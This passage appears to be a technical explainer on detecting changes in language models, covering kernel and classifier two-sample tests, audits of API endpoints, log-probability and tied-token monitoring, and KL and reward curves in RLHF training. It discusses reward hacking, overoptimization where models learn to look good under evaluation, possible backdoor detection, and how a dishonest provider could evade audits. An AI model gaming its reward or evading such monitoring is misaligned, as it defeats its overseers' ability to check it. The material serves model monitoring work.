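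The table below compares three of these functions on Llama 3 8B. It gives the share of tests that raised an alarm when the team added a watermark, stored the weights at lower precision, or changed nothing. Each test used 25 Wikipedia prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt.

| Similarity function | Watermark | 8-bit weights | 4-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 4% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
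| Edit distance | 14% | 16% | 15% | 7% |
| Hamming | 100% | 79% | 93% | 5% |

Exact match did better on coding prompts, where it detected 77% of the 4-bit cases. This is probably because a model is more likely to repeat a short piece of code exactly than a paragraph of prose.

### Comparing embeddings

To compare meaning instead of exact wording, the tester runs every response through an embedding model and measures similarity between the resulting vectors (lists of numbers). A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

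k(a, b) = exp( −‖a − b‖² / σ )

Two identical vectors have a similarity of 1, and the value drops to 0.37 when their squared distance equals σ. If σ is too small, every pair looks unrelated, as with exact match on long text, and if it is too large, every pair looks the same. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) uses the common rule of setting σ to the median distance between pairs. According to the same paper, two-sample tests can give different results depending on the space used to represent the data, so the result for two checkpoints may depend on the choice of embedding model.

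Embedding drift is a change over time in the distribution of these vectors. The simplest way to measure it is to average the vectors from each checkpoint and take the distance between the two averages, which is the same as MMD with the dot product as the similarity function. This works if most responses move in the same direction. If half become warmer and half colder, the average may hardly move, but a Gaussian kernel can still detect the wider spread. In either case, the tester must use the same version of the embedding model for both sets, since a new version would change the vectors even for identical text.

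An embedding stores a whole response in a fixed number of values, usually a few hundred to a few thousand, so it has to discard information. With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions of vectors are identical, but the distributions of text can differ even then. If two different responses have nearly the same vector, a kernel that works on the vectors can barely distinguish them.

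A test on embeddings may miss a single wrong fact. Changing "10 mg" to "100 mg" in a 300-word answer leaves the topic and almost all the wording intact, so the vector probably moves much less than it would if the older checkpoint answered again. The test may also miss a change in tone, because developers often train embedding models to place a question near a passage that answers it, whether the passage is friendly or curt. This training does little to make the vectors reflect tone. *Position* (2025) calls for text embeddings that capture implicit meaning as well as surface meaning. Some embedding models also cut off long inputs, so the test could miss garbled text after the end of an answer, like that in the *Ring-Zero* run.

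A small shift in the vectors, like a small difference in refusal rates, takes many responses to detect. Detecting a shift one tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as many responses.

This account of facts and tone is inferred from how embeddings work, and how well it holds will vary with the embedding model. A developer can check it by altering one fact in some real responses, or rewriting them in another tone, and measuring how far the vectors move. If that distance is small compared with the distance between two ordinary answers to the same prompt, a test on these embeddings will probably miss such a change at normal sample sizes.

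Token-based kernels have different weaknesses from embedding-based ones, so it makes sense to use more than one kernel. If a checkpoint starts answering "Sydney" instead of "Canberra" to a question about Australia's capital, the Hamming kernel detects the change easily, but an embedding might place the two cities close together. *Boosting the Power of Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2023) combines several kernels in a single test statistic, so the tester does not need to correct for running many separate tests.

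### Training a classifier to tell the checkpoints apart

Another approach is to let a machine-learning model find the difference. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, credit the basic idea to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman and set out five steps:

1. Label every response from the older checkpoint 0 and every response from the newer one 1.
2. Shuffle the responses and split them into a training set and a test set.
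3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Calculate the probability of an accuracy at least that high if the classifier were only guessing.

If the checkpoints have the same output distribution, no classifier can tell their responses apart better than chance, except by luck. The number of correct predictions is then distributed like the number of heads in a series of fair coin tosses, so this test can produce a p-value without shuffling. At a 5% false positive rate, the test flags a change when accuracy exceeds about 58% with 100 test responses, 52.6% with 1,000 and 50.8% with 10,000.

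In the example with refusal rates of 10% and 20%, the best possible classifier attributes every refusal to the newer checkpoint and every other response to the older one, and is right 55% of the time. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula, the test then needs about 620 responses, 310 from each checkpoint, for an 80% chance of an alarm, in addition to the responses used for training. If the classifier's accuracy were 51%, the test would need about 15,500.

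A more flexible classifier can find subtler patterns, but it needs more training data, which leaves fewer responses for the test. Lopez-Paz and Oquab saw no significant improvement from more flexible classifiers in their experiments.

One of those experiments used text. A small neural network with 20 hidden units had to distinguish papers from different areas of a machine-learning conference, such as Bayesian methods and deep learning. With 138 to 394 test papers, it detected the difference in every trial for all five pairs of areas, while the full MMD test detected it in 88% to 100% of trials. When both sets came from the same area, the classifier raised a false alarm in 0.2% of trials. But papers on different subjects use different technical terms, so they are much easier to tell apart than neighboring checkpoints.

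This method has the advantage that people can inspect the result. An accuracy of 55% is easier to interpret than an MMD² of 0.02, and a person reviewing the responses can start with those the classifier most confidently assigns to the newer checkpoint. If the classifier uses readable features, such as individual words with a weight for each, the tester can also see which ones it relied on. This helps because a classifier will use any difference between the two sets, including a stray blank line or a different style of apostrophe.

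Liu and colleagues prove that a classifier test based on accuracy is almost a special case of the MMD kernel test. Their kernel gives two responses a similarity of ¼ if the classifier assigns both to one chosen checkpoint, and 0 otherwise. The MMD then equals the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%, which is 0.05 in the refusal example.

The same paper criticizes accuracy as a measure because it counts a near-guess as much as a confident prediction. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) uses the classifier's predicted probabilities instead. Liu and colleagues train a neural network to produce the features for the kernel. They use half of the data to find features that separate the two sets as reliably as possible, then run the MMD test on the other half. This outperformed simple kernels and classifier tests on synthetic data, particle-physics measurements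 and images, but those results don't show how well it would work on text.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues gave the name Model Equality Testing to the task of checking whether two models have the same output distribution. Their study laid the groundwork for later research by comparing several tests on known changes and measuring how often each raises a false alarm. With an average of 10 responses per prompt, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the changes they tried.

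Results varied widely around that median. The test detected 8-bit weights every time in Llama 3 70B, 79% of the time in Llama 3 8B, 30% in Mistral 7B and 8% in Llama 3.1 8B. The last figure is barely higher than the test's false positive rate, which ranged from 4% to 7% across eight models. A developer cannot assume that a test that works well on one model will work on another.

The Hamming test was weakest at detecting fp16, a format that stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Its power rose slowly with more samples, although some of the other tests reached full power on this change. Gao and colleagues conclude that the two precisions differ in ways the Hamming kernel does not capture. The difference may matter to users, since Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on a set of 20 coding problems was 67% at full precision and 39% with fp16.

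Larger changes were easy to detect. Setting the temperature to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 raised an alarm in at least 97% of tests, and replacing a model with one from another family did so every time. Using more prompts increased power if the number of responses per prompt stayed the same. In the fine-tuning experiment described earlier, the alarms came sooner and more often when the training text resembled the test prompts. The tests worked better on tokens than on characters. For Llama 3 8B, comparing characters reduced the power to detect 4-bit weights from 93% to 38%, though increasing the number of responses per prompt from 10 to 50 raised it to nearly 100%. A developer comparing two checkpoints of the same model has the tokens and avoids this loss, but an outside customer often receives only the decoded text.

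The audit of commercial endpoints used stricter rules. It accepted an endpoint if its outputs were statistically indistinguishable from those of Meta's weights at either full or half precision. The team repeated each test on ten samples and flagged an endpoint only when at least half of the tests failed, with a stricter threshold for models that had several sets of prompts. Eleven endpoints still failed, including all four from Perplexity and all four from Amazon. Each audit cost less than a dollar per set of prompts.

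MMD also gives some idea of how far a distribution has moved. On the Wikipedia prompts, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 from the original, about as far as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a completely different model. The cause can't be determined from the distance alone, so the team read some of the text. Perplexity's continuations of one passage about a book kept giving the same publisher and year, while the original model's varied. The researchers took this as a sign that Perplexity's output had lower entropy. Such repetition raises the similarity within one of the two sets in the MMD formula.

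### What later work has added

Some later studies reduce the cost of testing. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) checks only which tokens can appear at all when the temperature is close to zero. *ASK-NN* (Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev, 2026) replaces MMD with a count of nearest neighbors among embeddings or the model's internal activations. Here, the older checkpoint's responses would be the reference set. For each reference response, the tester finds the most similar other response in the combined pool and checks whether it also comes from the reference set. With 100 responses from each checkpoint and no change, this should happen about 50 times. A much higher count means that the two sets have separated.

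MMD compares every pair of responses, or about 200 million pairs for two sets of 10,000. The nearest-neighbor test only finds the neighbors of the reference responses. In speed tests on a GPU, its running time grew much more slowly than MMD's, and MMD ran out of memory sooner. Zakharov and colleagues report that the nearest-neighbor test's accuracy was competitive with MMD's on synthetic data, on distinguishing human from machine text, and on detecting made-up answers. They did not test it on successive checkpoints.

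Other researchers have applied two-sample tests to related problems. *Detecting Machine-Generated Texts by Multi-Population Aware Optimization for Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2024) adapts MMD to distinguish human from machine writing. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) compares three dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but reduces the responses to a mean score for each claim. Its test pools the answers from two versions and repeatedly draws samples from the pool, much like a permutation test.

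Published results from embedding-based tests across training checkpoints are hard to find, so no established figure exists for how much these embeddings normally drift between consecutive checkpoints. The closest experiment uses the probabilities models assign to their own outputs. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) compared checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models, at intervals of 1,000 training steps. For each prompt, they generated 1,536 responses of 10 tokens from every checkpoint. They calculated how well an ideal classifier could tell neighboring checkpoints apart, on a scale from 0 (indistinguishable) to 1 (perfectly distinguishable).

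On seven very short prompts, such as "?" and "You", this measure peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, the outputs of one checkpoint differed sharply from those before it, but the next checkpoint returned almost to the earlier behavior. Arnold and colleagues confirmed this return by directly comparing the checkpoints on either side of the peak. Averaging over six checkpoints on each side made the measure much less sensitive to these outliers. The measure was also less sensitive on longer prompts taken from web text.

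If a developer compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, an outlier of this kind can cause two alarms, one when the behavior changes and another when it changes back. Gradual drift may cause none, because each step may be too small to detect even as the total change becomes large. Also comparing each new checkpoint with a fixed older one would reveal that drift and show whether a sudden change had lasted.

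## How small a change can be detected through an API?

Most people who use a language model reach it through an API, which lets their software send prompts to a company's servers and get text back. They cannot inspect the weights, and the company may change the model, or how it runs, without telling them. The Hamming test of Gao and colleagues works without access to the weights, but each comparison takes tens of thousands of tokens, so running it every hour is expensive. Two recent methods use only the first token of a response. In laboratory tests, both could usually detect the change made by a single training step, but they first have to account for the normal variation in an unchanged model's output.

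### Why an unchanged model varies

The same prompt often gets different responses even at temperature 0, where the response should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers store the model's numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0 because the 0.1 is rounded away in the first addition, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

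A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can affect the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the token probabilities. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, so to any one customer the probabilities vary randomly from call to call. When two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, this variation can change which one is more likely, and with it the rest of the response. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that log-probabilities (the logarithms of the token probabilities) reveal the variation even when no token changes.

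Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant kernels, low-level programs that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026), Gemma 4 31B running this way on one GPU gave byte-identical answers to each of 70 prompts across 700 calls over two days. In a further test with batch invariance switched off, the output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that the fix causes an average slowdown of 34% in LMSYS's own serving software and 61.5% in the original version from Thinking Machines Lab.

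A short null test can badly understate the noise. The medical-device study also queried Gemini 3.8 Flash through Google's services. The probability that two outputs differed was between 0.01 and 0.09 within a day but between 0.18 and 0.52 across days, although the model identifier stayed the same. A tester who had measured the noise on only one day would have flagged a change the next day, and could not have told whether Google had changed the model or only the machines running it.

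### Log-probability tracking

Some APIs return the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens along with the text. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use these numbers in a permutation test:

1. Send the single letter "x" and request one token of output. Do this ten times at each of two dates.
2. Average each token's log-probability over the ten calls. If a token is missing from one call's list, use the lowest value on that list, since the true value cannot be higher.
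3. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all *m* tokens:

S = (1/m) × Σ | ā_old(i) − ā_new(i) |

4. Shuffle the 20 calls between the two dates, as in any permutation test, to get a p-value for S.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 at the first date, and −0.53, −1.14 and −3.09 at the second. The absolute differences are 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09, so S is 0.06. The first token's probability falls from 60.7% to 58.9%. Detecting that drop with 80% power from the sampled tokens alone would take about 11,700 responses from each date. The log-probabilities show it almost directly, so ten calls are enough if the noise between calls is much smaller than the shift.

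To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five open models with up to 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned some versions for between 1 and 512 steps, using one conversation per step, and changed others by adding random noise to the weights or deleting a share of them. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that a changed model gets a higher S than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Log-probability tracking reached 0.915 overall and reliably detected a single ordinary fine-tuning step. Using a longer prompt, up to 33 tokens, improved the AUC by only about 0.01.

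The method was worse at detecting changes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. One LoRA step moved the smallest model about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step did, and it took 256 LoRA steps to move it as far. The noise in the experiments was also milder than real noise can be. The team mixed its prompts with random user requests in the same batch, but did not spread requests over different kinds of GPU, as a provider might.

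Monitoring with one call an hour costs $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, but a fresh sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. Running a full test every hour would cost about $1.40 a year.

### What the log-probabilities showed on live services

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which customers might expect to be the most stable. They found none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

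Nobody outside the companies knew whether the models had really changed, so the team set a very strict rule. It compared neighboring windows of 24 calls and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that a typical token's probability changed by a factor of about 2.7, presumably far more than one training step would cause. The live results therefore provide little evidence about the sensitivity measured in the laboratory. They don't establish the false positive rate either. The team asked four providers about earlier alarms, but two did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. On one endpoint the returned tokens changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

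The main obstacle is access. Only 164 of the 710 responding endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. In September 2025, OpenAI also began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models called through OpenRouter.

### Prompts on which two tokens tie

Black-box border input tracking (B3IT), the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, needs only the output text. It relies on border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens are tied as the most likely next token.

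The reason for wanting a tie lies in how temperature works. A model gives each token a raw score, the logit. If two tokens lead and their logits differ by *g*, then at temperature *T* the higher one appears with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

When the two tokens tie exactly, *g* is 0 and each appears half the time at any temperature. If an update raises one logit by 0.01, that token's share at a temperature of 1 rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a tester would need over 600,000 responses from each version to detect the change. At a temperature of 0.01 the share rises to 73%, and at 0.001 it is above 99.99%.

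For two leading tokens, the paper's formula for the squared signal-to-noise ratio reduces to p(1 − p) × (d/T)², where *p* is the probability of one of the tokens, *d* is the shift in the gap between their logits, and *T* is the temperature. When the tokens are tied, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio grows without bound as the temperature approaches 0. When one token is clearly ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks faster than 1/T² grows, so the ratio approaches 0. At temperature 0, a few prompts are therefore extremely sensitive to changes in the model, but most are nearly useless for detecting them.

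Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur. Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties they find to rounding and to variation between calls, which can push either of two nearly equal tokens ahead. A deterministic server would therefore show no border inputs at temperature 0, because each prompt would always get the same token.

To find border inputs, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one token. The tester then samples each border input 50 times as a reference. A later test samples the same inputs again and counts any token that appears in only one of the two sets as a change. If an input was tied between two tokens and now produces only one of them, a test with 50 reference samples is practically certain to detect the change.

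This rule produces many false alarms when the new sample is small. Three draws from an unbroken tie all give the same token a quarter of the time, so with five such prompts and three draws each, an unchanged model would fail the strict test in about 76% of checks. With ten draws per prompt, it would fail in about 1%.

The experiments used five prompts and three draws but replaced the strict rule with the average total variation distance between the token shares. This distance is 0 for identical shares and 0.5 when an even tie between two tokens collapses to one. On nine models with up to 9 billion weights, this test had an AUC of 0.9 overall and 0.87 for a single fine-tuning step. Checking every hour cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. AUC is not the same as power, and 0.87 still leaves considerable overlap between the scores of changed and unchanged models.

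The team found at least one border input on 73% of 131 commercial endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 78% after a longer search that included models that must reason before they answer. Two endpoints did not return their reasoning, which included the first token.

Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days flagged eight changes that lasted at least four days. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with 7 billion weights by a newer one with 14 billion. A much cruder test could also have caught a change that large. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* notes that the old ties may be gone after a real change, so the tester may have to search for new border inputs.

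### First tokens compared with longer responses

Chauvin and colleagues compared their method with two alternatives on the same altered models. One was the Hamming test with its original settings, and the other measured accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The last column gives the smallest share of deleted weights at which each method reached an AUC of 0.9.

| Method | Tokens sent per test | Tokens received per test | Overall AUC | Smallest deletion detected |
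|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities after "x" | 28 | 20 | 0.915 | 1 in 1,024, or fewer |
| Algebra questions | 210,000 | 9,900 | 0.878 | 1 in 16 |
| Hamming test | 29,000 | 20,000 | 0.670 | 1 in 2 |

The overall AUCs of the first two methods have overlapping confidence intervals, so the clear advantages of log-probabilities are lower cost and greater sensitivity to the smallest changes. In the comparison with B3IT, the Hamming test did better at temperature 0 than in its original form, but reaching an AUC of 0.88 cost $67 a year.

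Other tests fall between these extremes. *Behavioral Fingerprints* describes a monitor that embeds the answers to 800 short requests. It detected a change of model version, serving software or numerical precision at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe another test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask a model to pick from short lists of options such as numbers, letters or colors, because each model picks some options more often than others. They ask five such questions 50 times each, which costs $0.003 to $0.048 per audit. For four models that they examined closely, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. They were testing whether one model had been swapped for another, which is easier to detect than a single training step.

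### What an alarm establishes

A customer or regulator who has approved a model wants to know whether the company still serves the same one, so for them, sensitivity to any change is an advantage. It could even help detect backdoors, because training a backdoor into a model alters its weights, which may shift the probabilities after the prompt "x" even though that prompt lacks the trigger.

An alarm doesn't identify the cause. The monitor in *Behavioral Fingerprints* flagged one provider, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues found that an unchanged model could fail their audit if it ran in a different configuration. The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing changed, either. A dishonest provider could recognize the test prompts and send only those to the approved model, and a test that checks only the first token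 may miss a setting that merely shortens responses.

Developers can use the same methods on their own servers. A checksum can confirm that the weight file is correct, but not that the software runs it correctly. According to *DiFR* (2025), a developer with fixed hardware and batch-invariant kernels can rerun a request and check that the tokens or logits are identical. If the developer uses several kinds of GPU or serving software, the comparison has to be statistical, because harmless numerical differences would make an exact comparison fail.

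This sensitivity does not help a developer decide whether a deliberate update has done harm. A test that reacts to one training step will raise an alarm on almost every update, mostly over harmless changes. Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking as an inexpensive first check, with alarms leading to a fuller investigation. After a planned update, the developer has to start with that investigation. A training step on a harmless conversation and one on a harmful conversation can both move the probabilities after "x", and the size of S does not show which occurred.

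## What do KL divergence and reward curves show while training runs?

Long before anyone compares saved checkpoints, engineers running reinforcement learning watch live graphs of the average reward and the KL divergence, which are recorded at every update. The KL divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy, the frozen model from which training started. Both often move when training collapses. But they are little help in judging whether the reward itself is right, and a change confined to a few percent of responses barely affects them.

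### Estimating KL divergence from sampled tokens

For a prompt *x*, the KL divergence of the trained model π from the reference policy π_ref is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x) ]

where the average E runs over responses *y* that the trained model generates. It is zero when both models give every response the same probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 1 nat, the trained model gives its own responses about 2.7 times the probability that the reference gives them, on a geometric average.

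Estimating KL divergence takes little extra work because the training code has already generated the responses. In the usual procedure, which Lambert describes, the code runs the trained and reference models over the generated text, subtracts the reference model's log-probability for each token from the trained model's, and adds up the differences. Suppose a response has three tokens, to which the trained model assigned probabilities of 0.50, 0.90 and 0.40 and the reference model assigned 0.25, 0.90 and 0.50. The differences are 0.69, 0 and −0.22, for a total of 0.47 nats. A single response can give a negative total, although the true KL cannot be negative, so the totals need to be averaged over many responses.

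KL is averaged over the trained model's own text, so it rises sharply when the model writes text that the reference would almost never write, but only slightly when the model stops doing something. If a safety warning that used to appear in 5% of responses disappears completely, that change alone can add as little as 0.05 nats.

Some graphs show KL divergence in nats per response and others in nats per token, so published values are easy to misread. A divergence of 0.02 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over a 500-token response. A per-response curve can also rise just because responses are getting longer.

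### The penalty in the training objective

Most teams that measure KL also penalize it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights at OpenAI, using a reward model fitted to people's choices. For each response, the training signal was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Averaged over responses, this is the mean reward minus β times the KL divergence. The coefficient β is the increase in reward needed to offset the penalty for each nat of drift.

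The KL penalty keeps the model's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are more reliable. In Ziegler and colleagues' writing tasks, the reward covered only style, and the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty from a task that rewarded positive sentiment, the model produced continuations such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

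Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, so a difference in KL between two runs may come from the seed alone. To make runs comparable, the team sometimes adjusted β during training to hold KL at a target, changing it by at most 2% per update. The targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, for continuations of 24 tokens. This adjustment makes the KL curve level off by design, so an engineer should also watch β. If β has to keep rising to hold the target, the reward is pushing the model away from the original model more strongly.

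Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular way to restrain reinforcement learning from human feedback, and says that most implementations use it as of 2026. The penalty grows as the model diverges from a reference model, which is usually the instruction-tuned model but can be an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint. The widely used training algorithms PPO and GRPO also limit each update by clipping large changes in token probabilities. But teams often take only one gradient step per batch of responses. When they do, the clipping never takes effect and the KL penalty is the main restraint. A recipe called DAPO takes 16 steps per batch, while Tülu 3 took four for its smaller models and one for the largest.

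DPO compares the model with the reference inside its loss function, which has its own β. Some teams drop such penalties, as the ZAYA1 team did when theirs seemed to reward longer responses. Teams that do this can still log KL if they keep a copy of the reference model and run it over the generated text.

### What practitioners read from the curves

Lambert writes that researchers follow KL closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. He gives no threshold, but Verma suggests a maximum of about 0.5 as a starting point and treats a sudden spike as a likely sign of instability or of the model gaming its reward. Verma also claims that the warning graphs usually move 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. Verma's guidance comes from one practitioner's small-scale runs, and Verma tells readers to measure their own thresholds.

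KL limits also depend on whether divergence is measured per response or per token. The 2019 targets of 6 and 10 nats per response were 12 and 20 times Verma's limit, but they equal 0.25 and 0.42 nats per token, which is below it. A team that copied the limit without its unit could stop healthy runs or fail to stop bad ones.

In reference drift, one of the failures Verma catalogs, reward rises steadily and the run looks successful, but KL climbs without limit and the held-out evaluation score falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma blames a penalty too weak to stop the model from exploiting the reward, and recommends a β of at least 0.001 or an earlier stop. Some training setups replace the reference with a newer copy of the model about every hundred steps. This resets KL to zero each time, so the curve no longer shows how far the model has moved from its starting point. Verma prefers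 a fixed reference when the aim is to preserve the original model's abilities.

In a related failure, the model learns to earn reward with repetitive text. Reward stays flat or rises, KL goes up, and the score from a separate judging model drops, usually between steps 50 and 150.

A sudden jump in reward is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a skill or found a loophole. Splitting the reward into its parts can help. Verma describes runs in which the reward for correct formatting reaches its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. Either the model has learned only the format, or the code that extracts the answer is written for a different notation. Plotting the spread of rewards is also useful, because if every attempt at a prompt gets the same score, the model has nothing to learn from that prompt, even when the average looks fine.

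A growing gap between reward and a held-out evaluation is the most suspicious pattern, but it can appear even when the reward is not at fault. If the evaluation uses a different prompt template from training, the reward can rise while the evaluation score falls, starting from the first step. According to Verma, the sign of this mismatch is a high rate of formatting errors in the evaluation and none in training.

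The catalog is useful for diagnosis, but it lists broken runs, so it doesn't give a false positive rate. The developers' accounts of length and entropy don't give one either.

The evidence that KL tracks broad damage is stronger. Lambert summarizes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the KL between the original and trained models closely tracked how much performance on earlier tasks fell (R² = 0.96). They measured KL only on prompts from the new task, so a developer could estimate forgetting without testing the old tasks. But the result concerns average performance on whole tasks, which a rare new behavior could leave almost unchanged.

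### The sign bug of 2019

While reorganizing their code, Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. People were told to choose the most positive continuation of a book passage and to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The bug gave explicit text the highest score, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the passage was innocent.

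The text stayed fluent, so the team described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output." The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only after the run had finished. They suggest that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, would have let a labeler halt the training.

Flipping the reward would usually produce incoherent text, the team explains, but the same bug also flipped the KL penalty. The algebra shows how the two errors combined. Reversing the whole training signal turns r − β KL into −r + β KL, which pays the model to move away from natural language. Reversing the sign of the penalty as well turns it back into a penalty, and the net objective becomes

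−r − β KL

This formula isn't in the paper, but it follows from the team's statement that the model optimized for negative sentiment while the penalty still kept its output close to natural language.

Under the intended objective, the best policy multiplies the reference's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities add up to 1. Under the net objective, the factor is e^(−r/β). Both policies start from the reference's probabilities and therefore avoid text the reference would never produce. As a result, the KL penalty, which was meant to keep the model sensible, also kept the corrupted model's output readable.

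Ziegler and colleagues don't describe the graphs from that night, so we can only infer what the curves showed. The KL curve would probably have looked normal, rising at first and then leveling off as the penalty took effect. The reward curve would have risen, as in any successful run, if the code recorded the reward after the flip, but fallen if it recorded the reward model's raw score.

An idealized case shows how large that fall could have been. The team scaled the reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's text. If those scores followed a bell curve, the best policy at a KL of 10 nats would average √(2 × 10), or about 4.5, under the intended objective and −4.5 under the corrupted one, even though the KL would be the same in both cases.

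An engineer who plotted the raw score and expected it to rise would have caught the bug early, but the value sent to the optimizer would have looked healthy on its own. Nobody was watching either graph, so the incident doesn't show that an attentive person relying on them would have missed the bug. Anyone who read a few samples late in the run would have known immediately that something was wrong.

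### What a rare habit costs in KL

The sign bug eventually affected every response. Many faults affect only a few. Suppose the reference shows some habit in a share *q* of its responses and the trained model shows it in a share *p*. The KL per response must then be at least

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) )

The actual KL equals this minimum when training changes only how often the habit appears. For a rise from 1% to 5%, responses with the habit become 5 times as likely, so their log ratio is 1.609. The others become slightly less likely, with a log ratio of −0.041. The average is 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.041, or about 0.04 nats.

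| Rate in the reference | Rate after training | Minimum KL per response (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 0.004 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.04 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 0.15 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.14 |
| 1% | 50% | 1.6 |
| 1% | 100% | 4.6 |

Ziegler and colleagues held their models at 6 to 10 nats, so 0.04 nats is less than 1% of the total. Even a model that shows the habit every time can stay within 6 nats. A model that always does something the reference does with probability *q* has a KL divergence of at least log(1/q) from the reference. A limit of 10 nats therefore leaves room for any behavior that appears in at least one of about 22,000 reference responses, which may be how the explicit text could take over without a large KL.

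Sampling noise makes such a small increase in KL divergence harder to see. Assuming the log ratios of individual responses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, their average over a batch of 1,024 has a standard error of about 0.09 nats, twice what the habit adds to the divergence. Averaging over more batches reduces the noise, but the model keeps changing in other ways during those batches.

The reward curve is no better than KL divergence at revealing a change in one habit. If the habit is otherwise unrelated to the reward, the formula for the best policy implies that a bonus of about 1.65β would raise it from 1% to 5% of responses. Ziegler and colleagues used a β of 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, so an accidental bonus of 0.05 would be enough, on a scale where the rewards for ordinary responses have a standard deviation of 1. Only an extra 4% of responses would receive the bonus, so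 it would raise the average reward by about 0.002. Real training may stop short of the best policy and need a larger bonus, but the effect on the curve would still be tiny.

Counting how often a habit appears works far better, provided that someone already knows to look for it. A two-proportion test needs only about 280 responses from each checkpoint to detect a rise in the habit's frequency from 1% to 5% with 80% power.

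### Overoptimization

Even a reward without bugs can lead to overoptimization, in which a model's training reward keeps rising after its real quality has begun to fall. The best-known measurements come from a 2022 study by Leo Gao and two colleagues. As Bajaj (2026) summarizes the result in *Evaluation Blindness*, beyond a certain KL divergence from the reference model, quality on a separate gold-standard measure declined while the training reward kept rising.

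Lambert describes a similar experiment from the same year by Bai and colleagues. They split a set of human preferences in half and fitted a reward model to each half. One model supplied the reward for training, and the other only scored the results. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains in the first model's scores no longer carried over to the second's.

Bajaj concludes that the reward and KL curves together don't reveal this failure, because the reward goes up, as it should, and KL stays within its configured limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* supports part of the argument. Training pushes the model toward kinds of text that were scarce in the reward model's training data, and on such text surface features dominate the score. The survey adds that the result rarely looks like total collapse, because the model learns to look good under evaluation.

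Reward and KL both keep rising past the point where quality starts to fall, so an engineer can locate that point only with a separate measure of quality. The claim of "no signal" is right about this point but goes too far overall. In the 2022 result, quality depends on KL, so a team that has once found the peak could use its KL as a rough stopping point for a similar run. A different reward model would probably move the peak, and the team would have to find it again. In some of the failures that Verma records, KL also climbs steeply as the model exploits the reward. KL can therefore warn of exploits that take the model far from the reference, but it can easily miss others, such as the rare habit above.

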